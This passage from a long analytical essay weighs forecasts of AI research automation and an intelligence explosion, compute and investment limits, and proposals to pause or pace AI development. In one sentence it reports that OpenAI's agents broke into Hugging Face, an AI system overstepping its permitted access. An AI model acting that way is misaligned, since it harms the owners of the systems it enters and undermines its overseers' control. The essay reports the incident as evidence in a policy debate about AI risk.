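| Extend the share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
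| Davidson's toy model, if an explosion happens | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, filtered to match METR's findings | February 2027 |

The research taste method assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, so a forecast of automation in 2027, unlike Cotra's forecast of superintelligence, does not depend on compounding. The forecasters do need a reliable scale for research taste to tell how far the best models are from the best people. METR's difficulty in measuring progress on judgment tasks suggests that such a scale will be hard to build.

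The filtered model gives the earliest date and is the most fragile. Of the many possible futures the group's model produces, Lifland and colleagues kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026, as METR's figures imply, and took the median date. But before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model put the probability of a speedup that large at less than 4%. The February date therefore comes from the extreme futures of a model that had just failed to predict the current speedup. When the group also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, which implies slower growth since then, the dates moved later.

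Most of the other methods rely on Anthropic's staff, Anthropic's internal data or METR's analysis of them, so they are less independent than they look. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if METR's 1.9-fold figure is too high, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason. The group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent. It says the modelling may contain errors but thinks they are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

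Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's report is evidence only about automation. He says people who expect a long wait for superintelligence usually think that collecting data in fields outside AI research will delay it, and METR measured nothing that should change their minds. He also objects that the AI Futures Project's model treats the step from automation to breadth as another milestone of AI research, so evidence of faster research automatically moves the forecast date for superintelligence earlier. This criticism seems right to me for the 35% to 65% range, but less so for the automation forecast.

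His second objection is that the large uplifts reported at Anthropic have implausible consequences. If AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, he calculates, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best models. The share is so high because faster researchers are worth more than extra ones. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. By the same calculation, the headcount figure means that AI makes each researcher only about 1.3 times as fast.

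The two figures are not directly comparable, because GPT-5.2 was already useful and OpenAI may get less help from AI than Anthropic does. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be slightly higher than 1.3. But a question about what people would give up is harder to answer carelessly than an emoji poll, so the answers are a good reason to doubt the twelvefold figure.

Mowshowitz takes a position in between. He thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%, and he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down. He also thinks many people are changing their forecasts now because they paid too little attention to what the companies had been reporting for months.

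The AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts show how far small changes in assumptions can move a date. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A significant part of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before full automation. About three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding back to an earlier date, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. METR's report came out less than three months later.

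The pace of progress has a similar effect even without compounding. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of their scenario's pace. At that rate, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario fits into 2027, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July they had raised the estimate to about 75%, which would bring superintelligence about six months earlier, counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025.

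### Kokotajlo and Erdil

In an episode released on 27 November, Patel asked Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, how likely an intelligence explosion was to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the probability above 50% and Erdil put it at around 20%. Both thought the difference was fairly small, given what either number would mean for the world.

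They disagree mainly about what Erdil calls the software-only singularity. In this scenario, AI systems have a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data from the world, but keep finding ways to use them more efficiently. Efficiency improves by many orders of magnitude before progress fades, so that perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil does not think the evidence justifies much confidence in this scenario, and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years.

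Erdil's doubts fit the published estimates of returns to research, which fall on both sides of the threshold for an explosion. His own work on computer chess produced the lowest estimate. Without a software-only explosion, progress would still depend on new chips and new data, which people can add only so fast. This helps explain why his median date for full automation is 2040, even though he gives a fairly high chance of an explosion within a few years.

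Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI could learn any of thousands of unfamiliar games, that would be a good sign for the fast learning that Christiano and Kokotajlo expect, though it would still be learning from a simulation.

Kokotajlo considers full automation slightly more likely than not in 2027, and possible in 2028 or 2029. He thinks a large acceleration would probably follow, but admits some uncertainty. To put the chance of both before 2029 above 50%, he needs high odds for each, which means more than 70% if they are equally likely. Odds that high are defensible for automation by mid-2028 if the AI Futures Project's extrapolations are roughly right. They are harder to defend for the acceleration, because the evidence on returns and compute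 bottlenecks is so evenly balanced.

Other forecasters fall between the two. On the podcast that 张 reports, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, estimated that AI might surpass top experts at all cognitive work on a computer in three to four years. Patel himself expects superintelligence by 2030. The forecasts are easier to compare side by side, because several that sound alike are about different milestones:

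| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 | Company target |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | Extrapolation and judgment |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Extrapolation and judgment |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Judgment |
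| Kokotajlo | AI beyond any human expert, after an explosion | Above 50% before 2029 | Early automation, then strong feedback |
| Erdil | AI beyond any human expert, after an explosion | About 20% before 2029 | Doubts about software-only feedback |
| Schulman | AI better than top experts at all cognitive work on a computer | Three to four years | Judgment |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Similarity of AI research to mathematics |

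None of these forecasts includes a separate estimate for physical power. Christiano's one-third chance within a year is more aggressive than most of them but less aggressive than the AI Futures Project's forecast. That project's range for a similar milestone starts at 35%, over a period only about a month and a half longer.

### Is an explosion the right thing to worry about?

The economist and blogger Noah Smith writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether developers should slow down to prevent an intelligence explosion. He is increasingly sceptical that this is the right discussion to have.

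There is a good case for his view, because what AI can do to people depends on its abilities, whether it acquired them in six months or six years. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, before anyone had fully automated AI research. Software could also improve enormously within a few years without an explosion. A government that waited for proof of an explosion could prepare for such systems too late. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about the explosion but agree that society needs a workable plan in either case.

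Speed still affects what such a plan can contain. Christiano told Patel that companies' risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for them to notice and respond when things start to go wrong. They would have several chances to find and correct their mistakes over six years, but might have none in six months. Forethought points out that a software-only explosion would also be harder to govern than one that needs new chips and factories. Governments can see a factory being built and restrict sales of its equipment, but a better algorithm may leave no trace outside the company that found it.

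Smith's objection is about how much Christiano's claim should matter for policy, and it doesn't address the claim about speed. Mowshowitz thinks people should prepare for superintelligence arriving in 2027 and for it taking longer. He considers a plan inadequate if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it has no fallback for a later one.

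## Is AI development likely to slow down?

In his second Toronto lecture, Christiano accepted that the current pace of AI progress must end at some point, but he argued that nothing shows it will end within four years and that another ten years of progress are reasonably likely. Steady progress for that long could lead to superintelligence even without an intelligence explosion, though not within months.

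### Four years at the present pace

BetaKit reports that Christiano used the progress since 2018 as a guide to the next four years. In 2018 OpenAI built its first GPT model, which could write passable sentences but soon became incoherent. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at about twice its pace before October 2025, the next four years will bring as much progress as eight years at the old pace, and eight years have passed since 2018. The total would probably exceed the progress made since 2018, because the old pace was itself faster than the pace before 2024.

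The best models can now complete tasks that take a person a working week. By the same extrapolation, that length would grow to about 200 working years by late 2030 at METR's latest rate, or to a little over two working years at the slower rate METR measured up to 2025.

AI workers would also become far more numerous. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that all the world's compute could do the work of about 100 million people with GPT-5's abilities. If algorithms keep getting three times as efficient each year, the same chips could do the work of about 8 billion such people four years later. Christiano's extrapolation also reached billions.

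All these calculations hold growth rates constant, so they depend only on enough new chips and researchers to keep the trend going, not on AI speeding up its own development. Someone who rejects the intelligence explosion, as Naam does, can therefore still accept Christiano's four-year forecast.

A trend is only as reliable as whatever drives it. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people who extrapolate AI revenue without explaining why it should keep growing. It includes a joke graph from *The Economist* that predicts by extrapolation when the first 14-bladed razor will arrive. This objection applies less to Christiano's forecast, because we know roughly which inputs have driven AI progress and can check whether they are running out.

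He was also careful to say that there is no evidence of a slowdown, which is weaker than evidence that none will happen. How much weaker depends on how likely a slowdown is to give early warning. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 40% chance of a slowdown within four years. If half of those slowdowns would already show signs, seeing none should lower the estimate to 25%. If only a tenth would, the estimate should fall only to about 38%. A shortage of power stations is visible years ahead, but a financial panic or a dead end in research may not be. METR's finding of no obvious bottlenecks at Anthropic helps only a little, because METR looked only one year ahead.

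### Chips and electricity

In November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that the world's data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025. According to its *World Energy Outlook*, delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are already limiting growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and developers will not build all of them.

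There is some evidence of a slowdown in one of the main inputs to AI. How large it might be depends on AI's share of the electricity. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the projected increase. If we assume that they used 100 terawatt-hours in 2025 and that chips get 40% more calculation out of each unit of electricity every year, AI's electricity use would grow by about 37% a year. Its total compute would grow by a factor of about 1.9 a year, compared with the roughly threefold yearly growth that Kwa estimates. If AI facilities used 200 terawatt-hours in 2025 instead, the factor would be about 1.7.

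Better algorithms could make up the difference, if they don't themselves depend on growing compute. The table assumes that compute and algorithmic efficiency both used to grow threefold a year, and gives the pace of progress as a fraction of the old pace:

| Yearly growth in compute | Pace if algorithms are unaffected | Pace if algorithms slow down in proportion | Algorithmic speedup needed to keep the old pace |
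|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1 | 1 | None |
| 1.9 times | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 times |
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 2 times |

On the same assumption, METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's algorithmic progress is 2.8 times as fast as before, which would more than offset a complete halt in compute growth. But if new algorithms help mainly in ever larger training runs, progress would slow along with growth in the supply of chips. Davidson still considers this possible after METR's report, although he counts the fact that METR foresees no bottlenecks as evidence against it. On Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, METR's Joel Becker also discussed how much algorithms need compute.

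Leading developers' compute can grow faster than the world's supply of chips for a while if they take a larger share of that supply. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August that about a third of the compute coming online this year is for OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if the two companies took all of it, the compute they add would only triple, which equals about one year of growth at the recent rate.

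Individual training runs have more room to grow. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40% of their maximum speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month, which is more than most of this year's Claude models took to train. A company short of new chips could therefore still train much larger models, but it would have fewer chips left for experiments and customers.

Shortages of chips, memory and grid connections are already limiting the growth of compute, and probably will for the rest of the decade, because factories and power lines take years to build. These shortages seem more likely to slow that growth than to stop it. Slower growth is compatible with Christiano's four-year forecast, provided that algorithms keep improving at about their current rate.

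### Can investment keep up?

METR's Joel Becker argued in *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity* (2025), a recorded workshop, that physical limits on compute do not seem to hold back AI development before 2030, and that money is the more likely constraint. Todd notes that the price of compute has historically fallen by around 30% a year. At that rate, tripling compute each year requires spending to grow 2.1-fold annually, which supports Becker's view over a longer period.

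Suppose the industry now spends $500 billion a year on data centres. At that rate, it would spend nearly $10 trillion a year in four years, about 8% of today's world output. Before the eighth year, its annual spending would exceed today's entire world output. The IEA's figure of $4 trillion for investment related to data centres by 2030 is well below that path. Four more years of threefold growth would be extremely expensive, and ten would be impossible unless computing became much cheaper or AI made the world economy much larger. Christiano's ten years of progress would have to come increasingly from algorithms.

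Investors could also lose confidence long before then. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% on 5 November and stood about 12% below its October record. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending and opposition to new data centres. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The market then dropped so far that President Trump intervened to have him reinstated, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

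Yet Anthropic went public during the autumn market fall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, dates its stock market debut to 19 November, and Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, links to a Channel 4 News report that the offering took its value above $2 trillion. A company worth that much can raise $20 billion by selling 1% of itself. The fall has made it more expensive for some companies to raise money, but so far it has not stopped the leading developers from doing so.

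A longer fall in share prices would matter more. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a LessWrong essay, argues that AI progress depends on a cycle in which success attracts investment, which pays for the next success. In one of its plots, the apparently exponential progress disappears after adjusting for investment. On this view, if the cycle stopped, only the slow improvement in chips would remain.

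This goes too far. Adjusting for investment removes much of the algorithmic progress as well as the extra chips, because investment also pays for researchers and their experiments. A company with less money would still have the methods it had discovered, and its AI systems could keep looking for better ones. But a crash could slow the growth of experiments and staff at the same time, which would be hard to offset with faster algorithms. Money is the limit on AI development most likely to take effect within four years without much warning.

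### Why is revenue growth slowing if progress has doubled?

Patel raised this puzzle with Christiano on the podcast. Revenue is a useful check on benchmark scores because it depends on customers paying for AI, and Todd calls it his favourite benchmark for that reason. He estimated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing eightfold a year.

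If revenue depended only on how capable the models were, and grew by the same factor with each unit of progress, doubling the pace of progress would square the yearly growth factor. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year, so under these assumptions its growth should have sped up to nine- to sixteenfold a year rather than slowed.

Part of the explanation is that growth was unusually fast at the start of the year. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold. At that rate, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would overtake the entire world economy in a little over two years, so growth had to slow whatever happened to the models. Todd predicted in the spring that the pace could not last because there was not enough compute to serve the demand.

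The mix of companies also affects total revenue growth. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, much faster than OpenAI's. If Anthropic grows tenfold and OpenAI 3.5-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold when Anthropic starts the year with a fifth of it, but almost sevenfold when they start level, even though neither company has sped up. Todd therefore treated Anthropic's next few months as a test. If Anthropic kept growing tenfold after becoming the larger company, the industry as a whole would have accelerated, whereas if it slowed to OpenAI's rate, the old trend would have continued. The slowdown Patel asked about looks more like the second outcome, which is modest evidence against a broad acceleration.

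A shortage of chips could slow revenue growth even if AI were improving faster than ever. A company that sells access to its models can increase revenue by using more chips or by earning more from each one. If the number of chips available for customers triples in a year, revenue can grow tenfold only if each chip earns more than three times as much. Developers also want those chips for research, and as automated research becomes more valuable, they will want to leave fewer for customers.

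Prices in early 2026 fitted this explanation. Todd found that the cost of renting chips had risen 30% in four months, when it would normally have been falling. Weak demand would have pushed it down. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes how coding agents became a very large source of income for Anthropic while compute grew scarce. But these rental prices are from the spring, and the later fall in chip companies' shares suggests that investors have become less sure about future demand.

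The models may also be less useful than their benchmark scores suggest. Naam found a gap between their results on benchmarks and on AI companies' internal work, and the gap is probably wider for most customers, whose work is messier. Patel stresses that models learn poorly on the job, which would also hold back revenue.

If this is the main reason, it weakens forecasts that AI will soon be better than people at almost everything, but not necessarily the case for the feedback loop. AI could be speeding up research, where computers can check many of the results, without being worth twice as much to an insurance company. METR's assessment also included models that Anthropic had not released, which bring in no revenue until customers can use them. The revenue figures are therefore better evidence about how broad AI's abilities are than about how fast AI research is progressing.

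### Christiano's proposed halt

Christiano expects progress to continue unless people slow it down, and he thinks they should. On the podcast, he called on developers to stop improving the algorithms behind pretraining and reinforcement learning until they can protect those algorithms from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said, according to Constantin.

He first argues that these methods leak easily. "Extremely unsophisticated actors", he said, had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, reaching the messaging service Slack or OpenAI's shared code. He said this access was enough to extract most of the companies' algorithmic work. Patel mentioned researchers who had used Claude to reach OpenAI's internal code.

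Theft of AI models or methods matters most if a company later needs to slow down. A US developer might see its models becoming dangerous halfway through an intelligence explosion. If China had already stolen the models or the methods behind them, the developer could not stop without letting a rival pull ahead. Patel gives this as Christiano's reason for acting before the explosion starts. Better security now would preserve the option of slowing down later.

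Christiano thinks the security work would take at least several months, and possibly six to 12. He admits that few people share his view, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it. Mowshowitz summarises the proposal more broadly, as a pause until both security and alignment are ready. That could last much longer, because nobody has a comparable estimate for alignment.

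Taken literally, a halt on algorithms would not stop AI progress, because companies could keep buying chips and train larger models with existing methods. If compute and algorithms had contributed equally, progress would continue at half the old pace. If algorithms had contributed three quarters, as Kaplan's remarks might suggest, it would fall to a quarter of that pace. The halt would target the part of development that is easiest to steal and that an intelligence explosion would depend on most.

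### The case against pausing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes this passage and disagrees. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so any solution probably needs an international agreement. He would pause AI R&D as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the US is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume AI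 R&D, but go only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

China has not been receptive so far. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that when several AI chief executives called for slower development in September, China described the idea as a "Cold War tactic". Still, fear of China is a weaker argument against Christiano's halt than against most other pauses. If China can steal each new algorithm, inventing more of them gives the US little lasting advantage. The argument is stronger if Chinese companies can make the same discoveries independently, because a halt would then give them time to catch up.

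A company that stopped alone would face this problem with its American competitors too. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes a campaign focused on getting companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue, and that the two strategies can support each other.

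Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, offers a compromise in which a company would stop its capability research and move the staff to alignment and products, but resume training if its competitors did not follow. The company could define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. If the attempt failed, it would lose some time but not its entire position. Irving acknowledges that such conditions would require companies to act on ambiguous evidence about what others were doing, which they are not used to.

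Another objection is that a pause might become permanent. According to the LessWrong essay about the investment flywheel, investors would leave and restarting would be very hard. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks AI development is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, since people would hardly forget a technology with such large benefits. The two claims are about different lengths of time, since a pause could cause several bad years for AI companies without depriving humanity of AI forever. A halt of six to 12 months that let companies keep selling their products would probably frighten investors less than a general ban, though investors changed their minds quickly in the autumn.

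The timing of a pause also matters. Patel's episode with Kokotajlo and Erdil is subtitled "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Waiting might win more public support for a pause, but it also leaves less time before a possible intelligence explosion.

### Proposals to limit the pace

Amodei rejects a pause but wants limits on speed. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, including outside evaluators with much the same access as employees and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has also taken some voluntary steps, and OpenAI says it wants to pace development too. A speed limit would need a reliable measure of speed, which is still far off, since METR's range for one company is 1.3 to 3 times.

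Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, none of which is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. That might delay products, but a company could still use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would address this more directly by letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028, after the dates by which Christiano and the AI Futures Project think superintelligence could arrive.
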